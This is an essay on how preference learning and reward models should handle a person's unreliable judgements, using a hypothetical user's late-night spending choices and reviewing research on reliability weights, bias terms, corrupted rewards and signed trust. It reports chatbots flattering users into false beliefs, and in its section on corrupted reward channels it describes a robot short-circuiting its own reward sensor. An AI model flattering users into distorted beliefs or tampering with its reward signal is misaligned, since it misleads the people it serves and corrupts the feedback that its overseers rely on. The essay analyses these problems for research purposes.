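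To regret something, a person has to compare what happened with some standard. A user who sends a message the chatbot wrote, and then finds that the recipient has blocked them, still knows how they normally speak and can see that the message didn't sound like them. A false belief changes the standard. A user who has come to believe that their family is spying on them will judge the conversation by that belief and think it perceptive. Even bad consequences may not lead to regret. Some of these users lost money or relationships, and most of those who did still expressed belief instead. To someone who already suspects a plot, a quarrel with a relative can look like further proof.

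A learner that relied on regret would therefore discount the messages people regretted sending, but give full weight to the thumbs-up ratings from people the chatbot had misled.

Both results are partly due to how the classifiers worked. They often identified distorted actions and value judgements by the user's regret, so low ratings were to be expected. They identified adopted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see regret that came a week later or that a user never mentioned to the chatbot. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The ratings show that approval and distortion can occur together, but we can't use them to estimate what share of distortions people eventually regret.

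Even if users rate disempowering replies highly, a developer won't necessarily train a chatbot that distorts people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, the kind of reward function used in RLHF, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and used the model to pick the best of up to 32 candidates. This didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common, so the model neither amplified users' apparent taste for them nor corrected for it.

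The study also points to conditions that could trigger a flag before the user expresses regret. Signs of harm became more common the more users treated the chatbot as an authority, grew attached to it, depended on it or were in distress. Some of these users wrote things like "you know better than me", which an assistant can detect during the conversation. These are correlations, and many people in distress still judge well.

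### Flags that people already set

Some people know from experience that they will judge badly, and arrange for others to overrule them. Someone with an episodic mental illness can write a *self-binding directive* while well, instructing clinicians to treat them during a future severe episode even if they refuse. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) describes this as advance consent to involuntary admission and treatment. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, with revised rules since 2020, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

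*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on what patients think of these directives. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder in the UK who completed the survey, 77% thought the directives were a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 463 were in favour, and 89% of those said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. One described suicidal plans that return with every episode, and wrote that "I am convinced they are my true desires". This person could not recognise the distortion during an episode but could describe it precisely afterwards.

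These figures probably overstate the support. A charity emailed 20,134 people, and only 5.61% of them completed the survey or its version for carers. The question began with the statement that some people think the idea is a good one. Respondents were also approving of an idea, which is easier than signing a directive. The survey did not check what they reported about themselves against medical records.

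Still, these respondents had better grounds for self-knowledge than the gym members did. Severe bipolar episodes usually end and come back, and they leave consequences that a person can examine when well. A third of those who gave reasons had been involuntarily detained at least once. Self-distrust is most believable from people like these, who have repeatedly looked back on both the condition and its results when well. Someone with a new false belief has not had that experience.

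People don't need a diagnosis to exclude themselves from gambling. In Britain, a person can register with GAMSTOP, and every online gambling company with a British licence must then turn them away. *Cooling-off periods* are older and apply to everybody. A US Federal Trade Commission rule generally lets people cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesperson within three business days without giving a reason. European Union law gives people 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases.

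| | Self-binding directive | Gambling self-exclusion (GAMSTOP) | Cooling-off period (US door-to-door sales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the flag? | The patient, when well | The gambler, at any time | Regulators, on behalf of all buyers |
| What triggers it? | A severe episode of illness | Registration alone, for six months, one year or five years | The place and manner of the sale |
| Who verifies the trigger? | Clinicians, and in the Netherlands also a judge | Gambling companies, which check customers' details against a register | Nobody has to assess the buyer, because the contract records the sale |
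| Can the person cancel it while it applies? | Not by refusing treatment during the episode | Not until the chosen period ends | The buyer can leave the right unused but cannot sign it away |

The directive's trigger is the hardest to verify, because somebody has to decide that the patient is now too ill to refuse treatment. Gergel and colleagues report that the fear of acting too early has been a main obstacle to putting directives into law. Only 12 of the 565 respondents raised this worry, and most seemed confident that a severe episode would be unmistakable. The trigger can also be too broad. One person who rejected directives was happy and productive when manic, did the most damage when depressed, and feared that a psychiatrist would insist on a directive covering both states.

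GAMSTOP avoids the problem because it applies regardless of a person's state. This means it also blocks bets that the person would have endorsed. A flag on everything Ana does after midnight has the same drawback in a milder form.

A cooling-off period works differently from both, because the first judgement stands unless the buyer reverses it. The buyer has time to judge again once the salesperson has left, which helps people who bought under pressure and soon regretted it. It doesn't help a buyer who still believes a false claim when the period ends, just as a thumbs-down button doesn't help a chatbot user who still believes in the conspiracy.

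GAMSTOP's rules on cancelling are worth copying, because a flag that Ana can remove with one tap at midnight will fail when she needs it. GAMSTOP makes a restriction easy to add, but even after the chosen period has ended, the person must ask for its removal and then wait another 24 hours. An assistant could likewise accept a new flag at any hour, but remove one only after Ana has confirmed the request when rested.

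### The autonomy objection

The main objection to flags of this kind is that people have a right to make their own decisions, even bad ones. Of the 65 respondents who gave reasons for rejecting self-binding directives, 26 said something like this. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". An equal number argued that their thinking during an episode is valid, even if it differs from their thinking when well. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further, calling for an end to all involuntary treatment and to assessments of whether a patient is capable of deciding.

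Defenders of directives reply that ignoring one also overrules the patient who wrote it. A respondent who had given staff permission to detain them if necessary said, "It gives back the power to me." The UN committee supports a right to plan ahead, but Gergel and colleagues argue that some patients would use that right to request the treatment the committee wants to abolish. People who think their judgement remains sound don't have to write a directive.

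This reply works only if the directive expresses what the patient wants. One respondent had a controlling family and was afraid of what might happen. Others pointed out that they might change their minds and forget to update the document. The reply also assumes that people are entitled to make decisions while well that bind them when they are ill, which the objectors deny.

The objection is weaker against a reliability weight. A directive lets other people detain and medicate someone who is refusing, and self-exclusion stops a person from placing a bet. If Ana's assistant gives her midnight choices less weight, she can still buy whatever she likes, and only the assistant's conclusions about her change. The objection applies in full once the assistant acts on those conclusions against her wishes at the time, for instance by blocking a payment or moving her money into savings.

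## How can distrust be written into a model of human choice?

To act on Ana's remark about her late-night choices, her assistant has to express it in numbers. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely before looking at her record. Either Ana values saving 1 unit more than spending, or she values spending 1 unit more than saving. Her record is 5 to 1 for saving when rested and 11 to 3 for spending after midnight.

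### Lowering the weight

In the standard model, Ana chooses saving with probability logistic(β) if she values it more, and with probability logistic(−β) if she values spending more. The ratio of these probabilities is e^β. Each judgement for saving therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers saving by e^β, and each judgement for spending divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

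log odds for saving = sum over conditions of β × (judgements for saving − judgements for spending)

Log odds of zero mean that the hypotheses are equally likely, and the logistic function converts any other value into a probability.

If every judgement has a β of 1, the rested ones contribute 4 and the late ones −8. The total is −4, so the assistant gives a probability of 0.02 that Ana prefers saving. If it lowers β for the late judgements to 0.25, they contribute −2 and the probability rises to 0.88. With a late β of 0, the probability is 0.98. With a late β of 0.5, the late judgements cancel the rested ones and the probability is 0.5.

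Ana said only "less", which doesn't specify how much to discount her late judgements. A late β of 0.6 is less than full weight, but it still gives a probability of only 0.31 that she prefers saving. She may also ask for too small a discount. Suppose her late judgements deserve a β of 0.25, and she foresees 24% of the necessary reduction, the most that Augenblick and Rabin's participants foresaw of their own present bias. She would then ask for a β of 0.82, and the assistant would put the probability that she prefers saving at 0.07.

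Even a well-chosen weight may not protect Ana for long if the assistant keeps collecting late judgements in the same proportion and never asks her again when she is rested. With a late β of 0.25, the total falls to zero after 28 late judgements. After 42, the probability that she prefers saving is 0.12, although nothing about Ana has changed. Unless the late β is zero, enough late judgements that lean the same way will outweigh the ones she trusts.

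### Random answers

A low β describes someone who sees the difference between two options less clearly. If Ana sometimes taps the screen without reading, a different formula fits better. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2017 model in which people follow the standard formula 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise. For any share q of random answers, it reads:

P(A over B) = (1 − q) × logistic(r(A) − r(B)) + q/2

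If half of Ana's late judgements are coin tosses, together they contribute −3.8, and the probability that she prefers saving is 0.56.

The two formulas differ most when a lot is at stake. If one option is better by 20 units, a person with a β of 0.25 picks it more than 99% of the time, while a person who tosses a coin half the time picks it 75% of the time. So the assistant would need to know whether Ana still gets the big decisions right when she is tired.

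*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attaches a similar number to every comparison, the probability that the label matches the person's true preference. If this probability is one half, the label carries no information, and if it is lower, the label counts as evidence for the option the person rejected. A negative β, which *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also considers, has much the same effect.

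### Adding a push

Ana's complaint is that late at night she leans towards spending, which neither a low β nor random answers can represent. To represent a lean, the formula needs another term:

P(A over B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B)) + b)

The number b is the *push*. It is positive if the condition favours A and negative if it favours B, and it applies no matter how much the person values either option.

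Suppose the assistant knows that late hours push Ana 2 units towards spending, and keeps β at 1. The probability that she chooses saving late at night is then logistic(d − 2), where d is how much more she values saving than spending. If she values saving more by 1, this is logistic(−1), or 0.27. If she values spending more by 1, it is logistic(−3), or 0.05. Among 14 late judgements, the assistant should expect about 3.8 for saving if she prefers saving, and about 0.7 if she prefers spending. She gave 3, which fits a preference for saving much better.

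Each late judgement for saving now adds 1.74 to the log odds, because Ana made it against the push, while each one for spending subtracts only 0.26, because the push made it likely anyway. The 14 late judgements favour saving by about 2.3, and the rested ones bring the total to 6.3.

| How the assistant treats late judgements | Log odds they contribute | Probability that Ana prefers saving |
|---|---|---|
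| Full weight (β = 1) | −8 | 0.02 |
| Half are coin tosses | −3.8 | 0.56 |
| Low weight (β = 0.25) | −2 | 0.88 |
| No weight (β = 0) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Known push of 2 towards spending | +2.3 | 0.998 |

No weight from 0 to 1 can produce the last row. Lowering β treats the distortion as noise, so it shrinks the −8 towards zero but can't make it positive. If the formula includes a push of the right size, more late judgements improve the assistant's conclusion instead of worsening it.

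Developers already use push terms on human votes. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. A Bradley–Terry model turns their votes into a ranking. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site, added terms for answer length and formatting so that a chatbot could not climb the ranking through style alone. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient for length is 0.2381, about eight times as large as the biggest formatting coefficient. The site still offers this correction, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

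A bias can also depend on which options people are comparing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of evaluators who favour the man when comparing a male and a female job candidate. This bias can't affect a choice between two women, so a term that applied to every comparison would misrepresent it.

### How large is the push?

The calculation for Ana assumed that the assistant knew the size of the push. If she values saving 1 unit more than spending and the late hour pushes her 2 units towards spending, she chooses to save 27% of the time. If she values spending 1 unit more than saving and nothing pushes her, she also chooses to save 27% of the time. The assistant can't distinguish these cases from her late judgements, no matter how many it collects.

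In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for language models that compare pairs of answers. Such judges often prefer elaborate answers. A model of their choices can include a term for this bias, but if each answer appears in only one version, the size of the bias can't be estimated separately from the quality of the answers. Any increase in the estimated bias can be offset by lowering the estimated quality of the more elaborate answers, which leaves every predicted choice unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the comparisons contained no information about the size of the bias, and collecting 26 times as many didn't help.

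The usual software still produces an estimate because, as Xu and colleagues show, it in effect assumes that quality and elaborateness are unrelated. In a test built so that this was true, the share of the five best answers identified from one judge's ranking rose from 50% to 82% with the correction. But elaborate answers are sometimes better, and when that relationship was strong enough, the correction discounted real quality and made the ranking worse.

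They found a way to measure the effect of presentation by showing the same content in a short and an elaborate version. Because the quality is the same, any consistent preference between the versions must come from the presentation. Similarly, the assistant could show Ana the same offers in the afternoon and again after midnight.

Her existing record allows only a crude estimate. If her rested judgements are sound and she faced similar choices at night, the difference between the two sets of judgements suggests a push of about 2.9 towards spending, but with so few judgements the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 5.4. The assistant will conclude that she prefers saving if the push is above about 0.63, so values within the interval could lead to either conclusion.

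If the assistant has no other information about the size of the push, it also can't use the late judgements both to measure the push and as evidence of what she values. Using them to measure the push has the same result as giving them no weight. They become useful again only if the size comes from another source, such as an experiment. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, for instance, a single persuasive conversation moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points. Starting from an even split, this is a push of about 0.9 in log-odds, but it is an average over many people and is a poor guide to the effect on any one of them.

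Overestimating a push is more dangerous than setting β too low. A β of zero makes the assistant ignore whatever it could have learned from the late judgements, but an overestimated push gives it false evidence. If Ana preferred spending and late hours had no effect on her, she would still choose saving about 4 times in 14. An assistant that assumed a push of 2 would mistake those choices for resistance to the push and conclude that she wanted to save.

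### Mixtures of states

So far the assistant has known which judgements Ana made late at night. Many datasets don't record conditions at all. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk model what happens to a learner that receives judgements from people in different states without being able to tell them apart. In their model, a person in state s has a reward function r(A | s), which may differ from the one they have in other states. The learner sees only the average:

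P(A over B) = average over states s of logistic(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

In the simplest case, there is one normal state and one shifted state. If a person chooses A with probability p₀ in the normal state, the shifted state changes that probability by δ, and a share f of judgements come from the shifted state, then the overall probability of choosing A in the learner's data is p₀ + f × δ.

Ana chose saving in 83% of her rested judgements and 21% of her late ones, which is 62 points lower. Seventy percent of her judgements are late, so the overall rate in the learner's data is 83 − 0.7 × 62, or about 40%. This figure matches neither her rested rate nor her late one, and it depends on when the assistant happened to ask. If it had asked 14 times when she was rested and 6 times at night, and she had chosen saving at the same rates in each state, the overall rate would have been 65% and the learner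 would have concluded that she preferred saving.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that ordinary preference learning always combines unrecorded conditions in roughly this way. Preference learning of this kind follows a voting rule called Borda count, which ranks two options by their share of the votes. A learner can therefore apply a weight or a push only if the condition is stored with the judgement.

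In the push formula, Ana's values stay constant and her choices at night express them in distorted form, while in the mixture formula she can want different things at night. The two can be mathematically identical, because a change of 2 units in what she values has the same effect on her choices as a push of 2. Calling the change a distortion is a judgement about which state should count. Ana supplied that judgement, which the assistant could not have inferred from her choices.

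### Why shared errors survive averaging

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use f × δ to show why a large dataset doesn't remove a shift that raters share. If 20% of judgements come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, the overall share for A rises by 3 points at any sample size. This holds even if the raters never influence one another, since they can make the same mistake independently.

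Raters who work for the same contractor, on the same schedule, with the same disturbing material, may also have good and bad days together. This doesn't enlarge the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to detect, because similar judgements carry less information than independent ones. Statisticians estimate the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation between their answers. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The standard error of an evenly split vote rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, so a shift of 3 points can't be reliably distinguished from random variation. Checking whether raters agree doesn't help, because people under the same strain may agree. Testing the reward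 function on more judgements from the same workforce doesn't help either.

Training can then enlarge the effect. A rise from 50% to 53% corresponds to a difference of only 0.12 in the learned reward. But developers train a chatbot to seek reward, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12 / penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1, those odds more than triple.

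These figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and an audit, but have no measurements of how real raters change under strain. Most of the public evidence about strain comes from content moderators, who view violent and abusive material, rather than from people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the more distressing material raters have seen, the more they will favour answers that comfort a user unconditionally. Only companies with records of individual raters can test this. The planned pilot study would run 200 prompts on three versions of an open model to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It could not show that the raters' state caused any difference it found.

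### Estimating β by calibration

Researchers have also tried to measure the weights. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, they gave people a goal and saw how well they pursued it. When people pursue their own goals, their choices show only the product of β and the difference in value between the options, so a low β looks the same as a small difference. If the researchers assign the goal, they know the value difference and can work out β. When one of two options is worth 1 unit more, someone who picks it in 73% of trials has a β of about 1, and someone who picks it in 56% of trials has a β of about 0.25.

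In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from 20 calibration answers, five for each of four assigned goals, in a game where an agent moves around a grid of coloured squares. When the simulated person made many mistakes, a learner using this estimate did much better than one that assumed a β of 1, and about as well as one that was given the true value.

They also explain why it is safer to set β too low than too high. If a person never makes mistakes, their true reward function fits their choices best at any β, so a low value only leaves the learner less certain. If the person does make a mistake, the probability the model gives that choice under their true reward function falls exponentially as β rises, so a learner with a high β will reject the true reward function after a few mistakes.

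Calibration worked less well when the simulated people had systematic biases. It helped with people who cared too little about the future, but not with people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. For the optimists, the best β changed from one goal to another, so a β measured on an assigned goal didn't apply to their own goals. The standard model couldn't explain some of their behaviour with any reward function. In a small study with seven real people, calibration improved what the learner inferred from a task with slippery controls. It made little difference for simple comparisons, which the participants did almost perfectly.

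Calibration has a more basic problem in Ana's case, because it measures how well she carries out a goal she is given, and her complaint is that she follows a different goal at midnight. If the assistant asks her then to choose as a careful saver would, she may do it perfectly and still buy herself a coat afterwards. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty: their method assumes researchers can get a person to adopt a chosen goal.

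Later work has mostly estimated β separately for each rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that one number per person is too coarse, because someone may be reliable on some kinds of question but not others. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) sorts raters into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, and estimates a β for each combination. It then treats these estimates as fixed, but small errors in them can change which questions the system asks next, and correcting those errors may take more calibration data. Replacing topics with times of day would give Ana's assistant the kind of weighting rule it needs.

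### Lowering β with a bias detector

Horter and colleagues go further and give every single judgement its own β. A language model estimates D, the probability that the answer a person chose reflects a cognitive bias. The formula then lowers β as D rises:

β = logistic(k × (threshold − D))

The threshold is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. On the larger of the two datasets, the threshold was 0.4 and k was 30. A judgement with a D of 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05. With these settings, the formula works almost like a switch, keeping judgements below the threshold and discarding those above it.

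The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases, after the researchers removed those about stereotypes. They reduced each question to one unbiased and one biased answer, and gave the biased answer three of every four simulated labels. The unbiased answer can then win only if each biased label has less than a third of the weight of an unbiased label.

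The 67.6% accuracy reported above came from CogBias. The same language model had scored 42.4% before this training, so it improved even though most of its labels were wrong. Accuracy was 53.5% with five biased labels for every unbiased one. With equal numbers of each, it was 82.7%, compared with 47.9% for a fixed β. A second language model's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 60.0%. The first model's score on a general test of truthfulness hardly changed.

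The results on BRU also support the varying β but are less certain. The varying β gave 49.2% correct answers, compared with 9 to 10% for fixed values. Its score was 8.3 percentage points higher than the untrained model's, but with only 21 test questions, that gain was not statistically significant.

The method depends on the detector. For BRU, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT, which identified the more biased answer in 98% of pairs. For CogBias, they used a much smaller model, which tended to call the unbiased answer biased for some types of bias. They corrected this with 20 labelled examples of each type, about 580 in all, reversing the detector's scores wherever it got the two answers the wrong way round. The corrected detector was right in 82.2% of pairs. They also chose k and the threshold by checking which values best separated unbiased answers from biased ones. So the method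 used correct answers, although the detector was not trained on them.

The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias where the detector was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. The researchers also added random errors to the scores until the detector was right in only 57% of pairs, and the weights still did slightly more good than harm. They recalculated the weights for this test but did not train new models. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than consistent ones, because a detector that is consistently wrong about one kind of judgement will push the result in one direction.

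One of their tests seems to count against Ana's flag. When β depended only on whether a question was likely to provoke bias, and not on which answer the person chose, accuracy on BRU was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β. When it depended on the chosen answer, accuracy was 54.6%. Ana's late-hours flag is like the version that failed, since it applies to everything she chooses after midnight. But every question in BRU was designed to provoke bias, so the learner had no judgements from better conditions to rely on, whereas Ana's assistant has six.

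Copying the version that worked would be a mistake in Ana's case, because the assistant would discount her late decisions to spend and keep her late decisions to save. With weights of 0 and 1, the 14 late judgements would add 3 to the log odds for saving, and more late decisions to spend would not change that. Since no late choice could count against saving, the assistant would be assuming what it was supposed to find out. Horter and colleagues avoided this problem only because their questions, unlike Ana's, had answers that they treated as correct. A rule based on the hour at least treats both options alike.

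## Can the learner find the untrustworthy judgements without being told?

Ana's assistant discounts her late judgements because she asked it to. But she can report only what she has noticed, and people rarely notice flattery or a false belief. A learner that could identify bad judgements from her choices alone would protect her from these too. Several theorems show that this is impossible unless the learner also has an assumption that the choices don't supply.

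### Values and decision procedures

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns values into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A learner sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the reward function and the planner from it.

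Suppose Ana always saves when rested and always spends late at night. Each row of this table describes someone who would do exactly that.

| What Ana values | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Saving | Takes the option she values more when rested, and the other one late at night |
| Spending | Takes the option she values more late at night, and the other one when rested |
| Saving when rested, spending late at night | Always takes the option she values more |
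| Spending when rested, saving late at night | Always takes the option she values less |
| Nothing | Saves when rested and spends late at night, out of habit |

Watching Ana for longer can't rule out any of these explanations, because they all predict the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour.

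When several theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The explanations in the last three rows are hardly more complex than that. Given a full description of what Ana does, a program needs only a short extra instruction to treat it all as habit and set her values to zero. It needs little more to treat whatever she does as what she values most, or least, at that moment. These explanations are among the simplest, but they are no use to an assistant. For instance, if Ana always takes the option she values more, she never makes a mistake, and there are no judgements to distrust.

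The explanation Ana would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. One of the paper's examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay. A full account of someone's biases would have to explain why this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may answer differently at different times, so a record of behaviour doesn't contain all the details.

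This part of the argument is a conjecture and may be wrong, because if behaviour really does come from values and a flawed planner, its shortest description may be the one that mentions those values. Even then, simplicity wouldn't settle what Ana wants. The table's second row reverses both the values and the planner of the first, which adds only two minus signs to a program, so "she prefers saving" and "she prefers spending" are about equally simple.

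Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and that it can't derive these *normative assumptions* from behaviour. Ana's remark about late nights is one. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

Examining how a person reached a decision may also help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in with a strong hand, although Bob is betting very confidently. She may want to win his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. Her reasoning would show which, but only to someone who already knew what each step represented, and nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

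A learner can infer more if it makes stronger assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the learner assumes only that the person's mistakes become negligible on average over time, it can infer which action they prefer in each situation, but nothing general about how they rank the other actions. The Boltzmann model allows conclusions about the whole reward function, but Ana's late choices violate it.

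### Asking about midnight in the morning

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied a similar problem, in which the reward an AI agent observes and learns from differs from the true one in some situations. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. For Ana's assistant, the observed reward is her verdict on an option, and the late hour may distort it.

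A "no free lunch" theorem shows that if any true rewards and any distortion are possible, every strategy the agent could follow will, in some case, fall short of the best achievable result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

The proof pairs every world with its mirror image. Suppose that late at night, Ana rates spending 0.9 and saving 0.2. In one world, these ratings are accurate. In the mirror world, the late hour makes her rate each option at one minus its true value, so spending is really worth 0.1 and saving 0.8. The assistant sees the same ratings in both worlds, so it must act the same way in both. If it helps her spend, it loses nothing in the first world and 0.7 in the second. If it helps her save, it loses 0.7 in the first and nothing in the second. If it chooses between them at random, its expected losses in the two worlds still add up to 0.7. Whatever it does,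 it therefore has an expected loss of at least 0.35 in one of the worlds.

Knowing that distortion is rare doesn't help much. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which the agent knows that at most two situations are misleading, yet still ends up with nearly the worst possible result. The agent can learn how good a situation is only while in it, so if being there makes the situation look better than it is, the agent never gets evidence to correct the error.

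The positive result removes this restriction by letting the agent also judge a situation from elsewhere. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. They proved that the agent can learn the true reward of every situation if it can observe each one either from a place known to be undistorted, or from more than 2q places when at most q places are distorted. In the second case, the accurate observations all agree and outnumber the distorted ones.

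Suppose Ana buys a coat at one in the morning. If the assistant knows that her judgement is sound at breakfast, it can ask her then whether the coat was a good idea, and her answer settles whether it was. A breakfast decision about something else wouldn't settle this, because it wouldn't be a judgement of the coat. This assistant would also ask about purchases she hasn't complained about, unlike one that waits for her to express regret.

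If the assistant knows only that at most one of Ana's conditions distorts her judgement, it can trust a judgement she makes under two of them. But she may call the coat a waste when rested and call saving joyless late at night. To break the tie, the assistant needs a third condition, such as her lunch hour. It must also count each condition only once, however often it occurs. If it counted 14 late nights separately, they would outweigh the mornings.

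The theorem assumes that distortion depends on the condition someone is in when they judge, not on what they are judging. This assumption suits a faulty sensor, but Everitt and colleagues say that human irrationality probably calls for different ones. Tiredness may come close to fitting it, since it mostly passes by morning, but a false belief lasts. If a chatbot has convinced Ana that a worthless investment is safe, she will approve of it in all three conditions, and the assistant will treat her consistent approval as confirmation.

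### Trust, ignore or invert

A learner could also try to estimate how far to trust each source while it learns the values. Hosseini and colleagues, in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this with a reliability weight that can go below zero:

P(source k chooses A over B) = logistic(αₖ × (r(A) − r(B)))

The number αₖ is the learner's *signed trust* in source k. As with β, a higher positive value means more trust, and zero means the learner ignores the source. If the value is negative, each choice counts as evidence for the rejected option. Someone who reliably picks the worse option is as informative as someone who reliably picks the better one, if the learner knows which kind of person is choosing.

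The formula contains only the product of trust and value difference, so reversing the sign of every trust and every value leaves every prediction unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this reversal is the only ambiguity that matters, provided there are enough overlapping comparisons and the scale of trust is fixed.

They resolve it by assuming that most sources are reliable. Training starts with equal trust in every source and no difference in value between options, so the first step works like a majority vote. Trust then rises for sources that agree with the emerging values and falls for those that don't. With three reliable sources and one that preferred the worse option, the method learned the right values in all 200 simulated runs. It learned them backwards in all 200 when those numbers were reversed. With ten sources, it succeeded about 99% of the time when the reliable ones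 outnumbered the contrary ones, and did little better than chance when the numbers were equal.

The first step is important. When training started from large random values instead, the method succeeded in only 36% of runs with three reliable sources and one contrary one, because the random values had set a direction before any source had influenced training.

Now let the sources be Ana's two states. She chose saving in 5 of 6 rested judgements and 3 of 14 late ones. If one option is worth 1 unit more than the other, two explanations fit her record equally well:

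| | If she prefers saving | If she prefers spending |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in rested judgements | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Trust in late judgements | −1.3 | +1.3 |

The method would start from the overall vote, which is 12 to 8 for spending. Its trust in the late judgements would rise and its trust in the rested ones would fall below zero, until it counted each rested decision to save as evidence that Ana would rather spend. The same would happen if the 14 judgements had instead followed conversations with a chatbot that was selling something, and more sales talk would strengthen the majority. Forbidding negative trust doesn't solve the problem, because the best fit to her record would then be to trust the late judgements and ignore the rested ones.

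Assuming that most judgements are reliable is reasonable for a crowd of independent raters, but much less so for one person in different states, because the number of judgements from each state depends on when the assistant happened to ask.

Inversion can also go wrong when the majority is sound. Negative trust suits a source that consistently prefers the worse option, but Ana is more inclined to spend late at night whether or not spending is worse. If she buys a badly needed winter coat late at night, an assistant that inverts her choice will conclude that she didn't want it. In the simulations, the method assigned a trust near zero or slightly above it to sources that reversed their preferences only some of the time, so it doesn't invert every unreliable source.

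### What consistency tests miss

A learner might be able to find bad judgements by looking for contradictions among them. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who scored equivalent requests differently. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyses a stricter test that needs no repeated questions. If a single reward function explains someone's choices among A, B and C, the log odds of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A must sum to zero.

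Uneven attention usually breaks this rule. Suppose A is best and C is worst. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to spot. Every majority is correct, but the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to about 2 instead of 0. A standard Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B first because B beats C by such a wide margin. A developer who ran the test would see that something was wrong.

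The test does not detect a steady push. Suppose Ana values saving at 2, a holiday at 1 and a coat at 0, but late hours add 1.5 to the appeal of the holiday and 3 to that of the coat. She then chooses as if they were worth 2, 2.5 and 3. She prefers the coat to the holiday and the holiday to saving, each 62% of the time, and the coat to saving 73% of the time. The log odds around this cycle add up to zero, so her choices pass the test even though the learner ranks her options in reverse order.

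A failed test doesn't identify the bad judgements either. Xing applied the test to 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena. The contradictory part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. That difference is enough to reject the hypothesis that a single score for each model explains the votes. But uneven attention may not be the cause, because the votes came from many people who asked different questions.

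More elaborate models have the same problem. Xing proves that, whatever values and levels of attention we assume, some set of pushes reproduces the observed choices exactly.

Response times might help a learner separate a close decision from a careless one. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference. But response times wouldn't show whether something had pushed a person towards a choice, since Ana may buy the coat quickly because she loves it or because it is late.

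### Experimenting on the person

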